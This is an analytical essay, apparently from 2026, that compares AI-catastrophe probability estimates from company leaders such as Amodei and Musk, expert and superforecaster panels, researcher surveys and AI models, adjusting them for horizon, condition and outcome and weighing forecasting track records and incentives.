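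The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute didn't count this as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

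Medians also conceal disagreement. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Asked for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a famous mathematical problem by 2040, a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Experts are unlikely to agree more closely about an unprecedented catastrophe.

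### Smaller disasters and other harms

In the institute's summary of Wave 9, the median expert gave the major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were far less worried than AI experts about mass death, so their higher figure in Wave 9 suggests that they doubt AI could kill on a vast scale but not that it could cause harm.

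Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance of it happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. For experts, this implies an overall probability of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

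The panel also forecast harms other than deaths. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten to stay about the same. The panel forecast that reported US cybercrime losses, nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $70 billion in 2031 after rapid progress and $46 billion after slow progress.

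### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

In Wave 9, panelists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, including pandemics and nuclear war. With no assumption about progress, the median expert estimated a 4.2% chance by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100. Under rapid progress, the estimate for 2100 was 15%. The institute then divided each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

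Subtracting the AI figures from the totals leaves about five percentage points for other causes by 2100, both under rapid progress and when no pace of progress is assumed. The remainder is nearly the same under slow progress, where the 2% AI risk makes up 30% of the total. Subtracting medians gives only an approximation, but the experts apparently didn't expect rapid AI progress to make other catastrophes much more or less likely on balance.

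The experts did expect large benefits from rapid progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, in June and July 2026. The median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 after rapid progress, against 1.65 million after slow progress. The four extra points of catastrophe risk by 2050 amount to at least 32 million expected deaths (4% of 800 million), about as many as rapid progress would prevent from those three diseases in 28 years at the 2050 rate. This comparison leaves out most of the possible gains, including a US life expectancy in 2100 that experts put ten years higher after rapid progress than after slow.

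### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing catastrophe forecasts by AI models. On 10 September the median forecast of four leading models was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures were two to three times the experts'. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The forecasts came three months after Wave 9, so they could reflect July's security incidents and Coxon's resignation, which may explain part of the gap. In July one AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, but its record, like theirs, comes from questions that resolve much sooner than 2050.

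The institute introduced these forecasts by contrasting its experts' figures with Amodei's. It described his figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although he had not specified extinction or a date.

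## The figures compared on common terms

Lists of P(doom) estimates usually put company leaders and campaigners in one column. One such list, in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), runs from Altman at above 0% to Yudkowsky at above 95%. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, advises caution in comparing the estimates because their conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom" vary.

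In the table below, "not stated" means the speaker left that part out, and "none" means the question had no condition or limit. The group figures are medians, except Samotsvety's, which is a geometric mean of odds.

| Who | Date | Figure | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | May 2011 | 5–50% | Extinction | Within a year of human-level AI | Human-level AI arrives |
| Musk | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | Not stated | Not stated |
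| LeCun | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes people out | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mann | July 2025 | 0–10% | Extremely bad outcome | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei | June 2026 | 10–25% | "Civilizational collapse" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hubinger (team lead) | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Not stated |
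| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.13% | Catastrophe (10% threshold) | 2100 | None |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction | 2100 | None |
| Tournament AI experts | October 2022 | 12% | Catastrophe (10% threshold) | 2100 | None |
| Tournament AI experts | October 2022 | 3% | Extinction | 2100 | None |
| Samotsvety forecasters | 2022 | 25% | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | No other catastrophe first |
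| Adversarial collaboration, worried group | May 2023 | 20% | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | None |
| Adversarial collaboration, sceptics | May 2023 | 0.12% | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | None |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 5% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | None |
| AI researchers, question about control | October 2023 | 10% | The same, through loss of control | None | None |
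| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 25% | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None |
| LEAP experts | June 2026 | 2% | Catastrophe (10% threshold) | 2100 | Slow progress by 2030 |
| LEAP experts | June 2026 | 5% | Catastrophe (10% threshold) | 2100 | None |
| LEAP experts | June 2026 | 10% | Catastrophe (10% threshold) | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | 12.3% | Catastrophe (10% threshold) | 2100 | None |

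### Ratios and odds

Amodei's 25% is about 12 times the tournament superforecasters' 2.13%, five times the AI researchers' median, 2.5 times the LEAP experts' median for rapid progress and equal to the summit attendees' median. But his 2026 range started at 10%, which is about five times the superforecasters' figure, twice the researchers', equal to the LEAP experts' and 0.4 times the summit attendees'.

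The ratio between two estimates also depends on whether it compares the chances of disaster or the chances of avoiding one. Amodei's estimate of the chance of disaster is 12 times the superforecasters', but their estimate of the chance of avoiding one, about 98%, is only 1.3 times his 75%. Ratios are also limited because no probability can exceed 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of disaster at 99.99%, according to Axios, which is only four times Amodei's 25%.

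Odds avoid both problems. Amodei's 25% is 1 to 3 and the superforecasters' 2.13% is about 1 to 46, so his odds of disaster are about 15 times theirs. Their odds of avoiding disaster are likewise about 15 times his. The odds at LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% (1 to 9,999) are the reverse of those for Yampolskiy's 99.99% (9,999 to 1). Amodei's odds of disaster are about 3,300 times LeCun's ceiling, and Yampolskiy's are about 30,000 times Amodei's.

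| Compared with | Their figure | Amodei's 25%, as a ratio | Amodei's 10%, as a ratio | Their odds | Amodei's 25%, as a ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.13% | 11.7 | 4.7 | 1 to 46 | 15.3 |
| AI researchers | 5% | 5 | 2 | 1 to 19 | 6.3 |
| LEAP experts, no condition | 5% | 5 | 2 | 1 to 19 | 6.3 |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 10% | 2.5 | 1 | 1 to 9 | 3 |
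| Tournament AI experts | 12% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1 to 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Four AI models | 12.3% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1 to 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Summit attendees | 25% | 1 | 0.4 | 1 to 3 | 1 |

The last column also shows how strong the evidence would have to be to move each group to 25%. To get there from 2.13%, a superforecaster would need to see evidence 15 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A LEAP expert who already assumes rapid progress would need evidence only three times as likely, which one well-publicised accident might provide.

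### One person against a median

Each of these comparisons sets one person's estimate against a group's median. Where opinions vary widely, most individuals are some way from the median, so it helps to ask how many members of the group gave estimates as high as Amodei's. Grace and colleagues report that one researcher in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, so Amodei's 25% is unusual among them but not unheard of.

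Amodei looks more ordinary when compared with the answers to the direct questions. On the question about AI advances in general, the median answer was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range must lie between 0% and 5%, so the top lies between 19% and 24%, and Amodei's 25% falls in the highest quarter of answers. On the question about losing control, the middle half spanned 29 points, so at least a quarter of those researchers gave 29% or more, which is higher than any figure Amodei has given.

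Shendruk objects to medians altogether, arguing that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. If she is right, comparing the figures cannot show whose is closer to the truth, but it can still show how far people's stated beliefs differ.

### Adjusting for the horizon

Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while the LEAP experts' figures run to 2050 and 2100. The simplest conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. If someone gives a catastrophe probability P within T years, the matching yearly risk is

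h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years is equivalent to about 1.05% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). The LEAP experts' 5% by 2050 after rapid progress covers about 24.5 years, which is equivalent to about 0.21% a year. Hubinger's annual figure is therefore at least five times theirs, compared with twice theirs before the conversion.

| Figure | Years covered | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
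| Hubinger, above 10% in ten years | 10 | Above 1.05% |
| Summit attendees, 25% before 2100 | 74 | 0.39% |
| LEAP experts after rapid progress, 5% by 2050 | 24.5 | 0.21% |
| Tournament AI experts, 12% by 2100 | 78 | 0.16% |
| LEAP experts after rapid progress, 10% by 2100 | 74.5 | 0.14% |
| LEAP experts with no condition, 5% by 2100 | 74.5 | 0.07% |
| AI researchers, 5% within 100 years | 100 | 0.05% |
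| Tournament superforecasters, 2.13% by 2100 | 78 | 0.03% |

Small errors in a deadline have a large effect on the yearly risk. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his "next decade" as "by 2030", which puts the same 10% into little more than four years and raises the yearly risk to about 2.4%.

Assuming a constant yearly risk hides differences in when people expect the danger to come. The tournament's follow-up survey also asked about extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. Hadshar reports that moving the date from 2100 to 2200 raised the AI experts' median only from 6% to 7%, while the superforecasters' rose from 1% to 3%. A constant yearly risk from 2022 would have raised the experts' median to about 13% and the superforecasters' to 2.3%. The experts apparently thought that humanity would either perish fairly soon after AGI arrived or be reasonably safe, while the superforecasters'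 answers fit a continuing danger.

Extending Hubinger's estimate past 2036 at a constant 1.05% a year also misrepresents him, because he has never said that the risk will stay at that rate and may well think that the next ten years will decide whether a catastrophe happens. It is safer to estimate the LEAP experts' probability for the same ten years from their figures for 2030 and 2050, assuming a constant rate only between those dates. This gives about 2.2% by September 2036 if progress is rapid and 0.8% without that condition. Hubinger's 10% is at least 4.6 times the higher estimate and about 13 times the lower.

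The true gap must be wider, because Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies, and the LEAP experts the chance that at least a tenth of humanity does. The tournament's AI experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2050 was about 4.5 times as likely as extinction (5% versus 1.1%). If the same ratio held for the LEAP experts, they would put extinction by 2036 at about 0.5% given rapid progress, and Hubinger's figure would be at least 20 times theirs.

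Amodei's figures have no end date, but at the yearly risk implied by the LEAP experts' 10% by 2100, the total risk would take about 200 years to reach his 25%. In September 2026 he was warning about what AI agents might do within six to twelve months, so he is unlikely to have had centuries in mind. A difference in horizon therefore probably doesn't explain why his estimate is higher than theirs.

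### Adjusting for the condition

The LEAP experts' unconditional probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, between their 2% after slow progress and their 10% after rapid progress. This is the expected order, because one person's overall probability is a weighted average of their conditional ones. The medians also follow this order if every expert thinks that rapid progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress and that the danger from moderate progress falls between the two.

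The weights, however, do not carry over to the medians. An invented panel of three, with only slow and rapid progress possible, shows why.

| Panellist | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| C | 50% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 10% | 3% |

Each row is consistent, but the medians may not be consistent with each other, because the median in each column can come from a different person. Combining them gives an overall risk of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%, twice the true median. Working backwards from the medians of 2%, 3% and 10% implies a 12.5% chance of rapid progress, although two of the three panellists put it at 50%. Murphy and colleagues met a related problem when panellists divided 100% among the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. They reported averages for that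 question because three medians need not add up to 100%.

Whether the comparison assumes rapid AI progress matters a good deal for Amodei. Murphy and colleagues describe the heads of leading AI companies as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050 if it arrives before 2100. Someone who is nearly certain of rapid progress would give almost the same probability of catastrophe whether or not the question assumes it. If that describes Amodei, his 25% should be compared with the experts' 10%, which assumes rapid progress, and not their unconditional 5%. The ratio would then fall from five to 2.5, and half of the apparent disagreement about danger would be about the speed of AI progress.

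The AI models' forecasts also rise with faster progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute tested them under a much milder condition. It asked each model to assume that the best score on an index of AI capabilities six months later would reach the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast. The model's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 then rose by a factor of about 1.4. The LEAP experts' estimates for 2030 differ twelvefold between the slow and rapid scenarios, but those scenarios are years of progress apart.

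### Adjusting for the outcome

Every human extinction is also a case of things going really badly, so for any one person and one horizon

P(extinction) ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ P(things go really badly)

One speaker's probability for a broadly defined event can therefore exceed another's for a narrowly defined one, even if they agree about everything. The LEAP experts' figures for 2050 drop from 62% for a major harm event to 2% for a catastrophe, so they would presumably give 25% for some event in between.

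Amodei's 25% would match the median LEAP expert's estimate after rapid progress if 40% of the very bad outcomes he has in mind killed at least a tenth of humanity. The share would have to be 20% to match the same experts' estimate with no condition, and 8.5% to match the tournament superforecasters' estimate. If the share were 20%, he would be less worried about rapid progress than the median LEAP expert. He has said nothing in public that rules out either 20% or 40%, so the difference in definitions could account for the whole gap between his estimate and theirs.

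Amodei may also count permanent disempowerment, which the LEAP question leaves out, so the difference in definitions can also work in the other direction. AI Impacts' question to researchers and the summit organisers' question both covered disempowerment, so their medians of 5% and 25% are better matches for his outcome. But one median is five times the other, so they don't settle where he stands among people who know the subject.

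Unlike the other leaders' figures, Musk's already refers to the narrowest outcome, the end of humanity. The bottom of his range, 10%, is 3.3 times the tournament AI experts' median for extinction and 26 times the superforecasters'. The top is about 7 times the experts' median and 53 times the superforecasters'. The AI researchers' 5%, which covers disempowerment as well as extinction, is half of Musk's lowest figure. He gave no time horizon, but at the yearly rate implied by the tournament experts' median, the risk of extinction would take about 270 years to reach 10%.

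Legg's 2011 estimate, for extinction within a year of human-level AI, also remains high after adjustment. The most comparable group figure is the 6% that the tournament's AI experts gave to extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Their question allowed at least 30 years after AGI and counted every cause of extinction, yet Legg's lowest number is almost as high.

LeCun's estimate is lower than the groups' on any definition of doom. The superforecasters' median for extinction is 38 times the upper limit he gave. He has since described P(doom) as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. The superforecasters also considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they reversed the order for extinction, at 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI.

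### Leaders who gave no number

Five of the company leaders in the earlier list have given figures: Legg, Musk, LeCun, Mann and Amodei. The midpoints of their ranges are 27.5% for Legg, 15% for Musk, 5% for Mann and 17.5% for Amodei, using his latest range. LeCun's figure is a ceiling of 0.01%. The median of the five is 15%, but this is too small a group to represent company leaders in general.

Altman, Hassabis and Pichai have each discussed the risk without giving a number. If all three privately thought the probability was close to zero, the median of the eight leaders would be about 2.5%, roughly the same as the tournament superforecasters' figure for catastrophe. If all three thought it was 50%, the median would be 22.5%. Adding the chief executives of Microsoft and Meta, who have no figure on record, would bring the group to ten, half of them without a stated number. The median could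 then be anywhere from almost zero to about 39%, even if none of those five believes the probability is above 50%.

Lists that print "above 0%" in a column of numbers hide the fact that it is not a specific estimate. Readers averaging the column are not justified in counting that entry as zero, which lowers the average, or in skipping it, which treats the leaders who gave numbers as representative of those who did not.

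Only some of the company leaders who gave a number see more danger than the independent panels do. Musk and Legg do, and so does Amodei compared with most panels, if his words mean roughly what they seem to mean. LeCun does not, and Mann's case is unclear because his 0–10% range contains most of the panels' medians.

### Size and direction of the gap

Amodei's estimate is between one and 2.5 times as high as that of the LEAP experts, the most recent broad panel, when both assume rapid progress. Differences in wording could explain that entire gap. His estimate is between two and five times as high as that of the AI researchers of 2023, and wording is less able to explain this gap because their question covered an outcome about as broad as his. It is five to 12 times as high as that of the superforecasters of 2022, but they answered before ChatGPT existed.

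There is no good basis for scaling the older figures up to allow for four years of AI progress. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% in 2022, and the LEAP experts put it at 5% in 2026. The second group includes economists and policy specialists and has fewer ties to effective altruism, so the drop shows that the choice of experts can matter more than the passing of four years, not that experts have become less worried.

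Other groups and individuals sometimes give higher estimates than the leaders. The summit attendees' median equals the top of Amodei's range and exceeds Musk's. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, twice Amodei's highest figure and for a narrower outcome. Shendruk lists Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at above 80%. Hinton is closer to the leaders. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics columnist Harford (2026) quotes him recently telling the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable".

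The highest group figure comes from a March 2026 event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience the same questions before and after a talk and discussion, and 89 people answered both times. Afterwards, their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. In odds, that is seven times Amodei's 25%.

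But the question assumed that AI development would go on unimpeded. A person could answer 70% and still expect governments to step in and bring the real risk down to 10%, which is close to the distinction Pichai drew between the underlying risk and his own optimism. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about that book and had just heard the case for it, and Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. So the 70% doesn't measure what informed people in general believe.

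Amodei's and Musk's figures fall somewhere in the middle. People who work on existential risk or attend talks about it tend to give figures at least as high, while superforecasters, AI researchers and the broad LEAP panel give lower ones. Even after adjustment, Hubinger's figure is at least 4.6 times the LEAP experts' estimate for the same decade, and probably about 20 times if both figures refer to extinction.

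## Past accuracy and incentives

No forecast of an AI catastrophe has reached its target date yet, so the track records of company leaders and panels consist of their other predictions, mostly about how fast AI would improve. A forecaster who gains from giving a high or low figure may also skew it.

### The tournament questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

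Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The median's advantage over individuals is a reason to trust a panel's median over any one member's figure, and over a company leader's figure unless the leader forecasts much better than the panel's members do.

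Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both made large errors. They expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

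| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the same general improvement in AI models produced all four. The evidence therefore favours the experts by somewhere between roughly 3 to 1, the ratio from a single question, and 65 to 1.

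### Leaders' predictions and the 2025 panel

When Murphy and colleagues published the first LEAP results in November 2025, they set the panel's forecasts beside public predictions by four company leaders.

| Leader | Date | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | December 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and smarter than everyone combined by 2030 | First part missed, second open |
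| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI probably arrives during Donald Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| Hassabis | August 2025 | Something one could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five | Open until 2030–2035 |

Murphy and colleagues concede that none of these predictions matches a panel question exactly, but they found that the median expert expected much slower progress. The clearest test so far is FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student in the field several days. When the panel answered, the best AI score was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. AI models reached 94% by September 2026.

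The median expert also gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions of which only one had been settled. OpenAI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this outcome alone does not prove that the experts were badly calibrated. But if they had spread their 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have put only about 5% on a solution by September 2026.

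AI company leaders have also made forecasts that proved wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, of which five had settled by September 2026. Only the forecast that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four that failed were Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, a forecast by Musk for the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and an old one by Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five forecasts are too few to establish a success rate, and a site that tracks well-known predictions will collect unusually bold ones. Some LEAP panellists had already noted leaders' failed forecasts. One called Amodei's coding forecast "a fantastic dud", and another pointed to Musk's years of promises about self-driving cars.

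### How far off each group was

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months.

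His examples cover revenue as well as test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person three hours, but it reached that level in April.

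AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. Todd reports that the median respondent to AI Impacts' 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. The 5% median for extinction or disempowerment came from the same population of researchers.

Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so a finding that nearly everyone expected AI progress to be too slow supports his earlier view. He also chose which forecasts to score. But he publishes his own errors, including a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 and a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most.

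Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored a deliberately fast scenario that they had helped to write. They first estimated that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At the revised pace, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead takes 16 months, which fits Todd's rule. A survey in which volunteers forecast AI progress for 2025 is an exception. Their combined forecast was about right on test scores and too low only on revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Careful outsiders could therefore keep up with AI's progress, at least over a single year.

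The leaders look much more accurate under Todd's rule than on the ledger, but the two assessments are compatible. A prediction for six months ahead that comes true after a year is a miss on the ledger but a good forecast under Todd's rule. A forecast that is a few months too early is more useful for planning a response to AI than one that is decades too late.

### From progress to catastrophe

A good record of forecasting AI progress is only weak evidence that a person's estimates of AI catastrophe are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so participants who had forecast the near future well were about as worried as those who had forecast it badly.

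The panels' errors about the speed of AI progress affect their overall figures, because the experts expect more danger after rapid progress. But even if rapid progress were certain, the median LEAP expert's figure for 2100 would rise only from 5% to 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range. For the figure to reach 25%, the panel would also have to be wrong about how dangerous very capable AI is, and no question settled so far has tested that.

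The same correction gives an even smaller number for the 2022 superforecasters. Their median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was only 1%, even when they assumed AGI by 2070.

Forecasting a catastrophe partly means forecasting AI's effects on society, and the leaders' record on those effects is weaker than their record on what AI can do. Amodei suggested in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, and Musk agreed with a claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier trends continued. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The leaders' deadlines have not passed, but so far AI has advanced much faster than the panels expected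 without causing the upheaval that the leaders described. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration relied on this kind of slow social change when they argued that catastrophe was unlikely. Their argument would offer little reassurance if the danger came from a few AI systems acting on their own, since that could happen without any change in the labour market.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

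Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and has an interest in what listeners believe. Cheap talk can still be informative, but only if speakers with different beliefs would send different messages.

Suppose a listener thinks a company leader is equally likely to privately consider the risk high or negligible. Suppose also that 90% of leaders who consider it high would announce 20%, and that 30% of those who consider it negligible would announce 20% for publicity. After hearing "20%", the listener should be 75% confident that the leader considers the risk high, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If 90% of leaders who consider the risk negligible would also say "20%" for publicity, the listener should remain at 50%.

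A costly signal is an action that only a sincere person would find worth the cost. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) collects examples from people who left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving Anthropic. These sacrifices are strong evidence that both people believe what they say, but their beliefs could still be wrong.

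Company leaders have made no comparable sacrifice. The economist Dean Baker considers this decisive, arguing in *The Big Whine* (Baker, 2026) that leaders who really feared a catastrophe would shut their companies down, as a fertiliser maker should if it discovered that its product caused cancer in millions of people.

The comparison with a fertiliser maker fails in one respect, because closing the fertiliser maker would remove its poison, while an AI company's rivals would carry on without it. A leader who put the chance of collapse at 20% with his company and 22% without it would have good reason to keep going. Amodei has made an argument of this form about Anthropic, though it is a convenient one for anyone who already owns an AI company. A leader who put the chance at 0.1% would also keep going, for the money, so an observer cannot tell from a leader's staying in business which of these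 estimates he holds.

Statements to investors might seem more reliable because companies can be penalized for misleading them. Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk disclosures take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

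The penalties mostly encourage companies to include more warnings, however. A company that omits a danger from its filing may be sued if the danger materialises, while an extra warning does it very little harm. Lawyers therefore list remote risks along with likely ones, and "could pose" is compatible with any probability above zero. The length of a risk section doesn't measure danger either. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the word counts of several technology companies' risk sections. Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but the second longest, at 50,400, came from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

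According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the company told investors that its returns on safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive. These are the more revealing parts of the filing because they make Anthropic look worse and don't help it sell shares.

### Reasons to overstate the danger

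Critics most often accuse the leaders of using their warnings as marketing. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The writer Ioan Marc Jones calls this "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), Jones adds that journalists repeat the leaders' round numbers without asking for evidence. Amodei replied in June to critics including Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). Huang also has a financial interest, since a slowdown in AI development would cut demand for Nvidia's chips.

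The media scholar Michael Serazio makes a subtler version of the charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), arguing that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, and a product that could destroy humanity sounds powerful enough to justify them. This version is hard to refute because it does not depend on anybody lying, but it gives no reason to think that the leaders' figures are too high, since a true warning would have the same commercial effect as a false one.

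Serazio's own research also fits poorly with the claim that the warnings are marketing. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and empowerment, with people using AI to run a book club or write a letter. Warnings of extinction might still appeal to investors, but Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days after the September warnings. A few days of trading prove little, because many other things move share prices.

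Alexander's main reply is that Amodei worried about AI's dangers before Anthropic existed, so he can't have invented these views to sell its shares. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and he hoped that they could learn to cooperate.

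The early record is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but it doesn't show that his probability is accurate, and it may point to selection bias. People who thought in 2013 that AI would transform the world were more likely than others to found AI companies, and many of them also thought it might destroy the world. Leaders' average figure could therefore be too high even if every leader is honest, for the same reason that attendees of a conference on existential risk give high figures.

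Alexander also argues that experts with no company ties are just as worried as company leaders. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, more than half of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That puts the typical researcher at the bottom of Amodei's range, so his concern is not limited to people with a commercial interest in AI. But "just as worried" is an overstatement, because LEAP's experts gave lower figures and a researcher at 10% is well below a leader at 25%. Christiano, whom Alexander cites as an independent voice, has since joined OpenAI's board.

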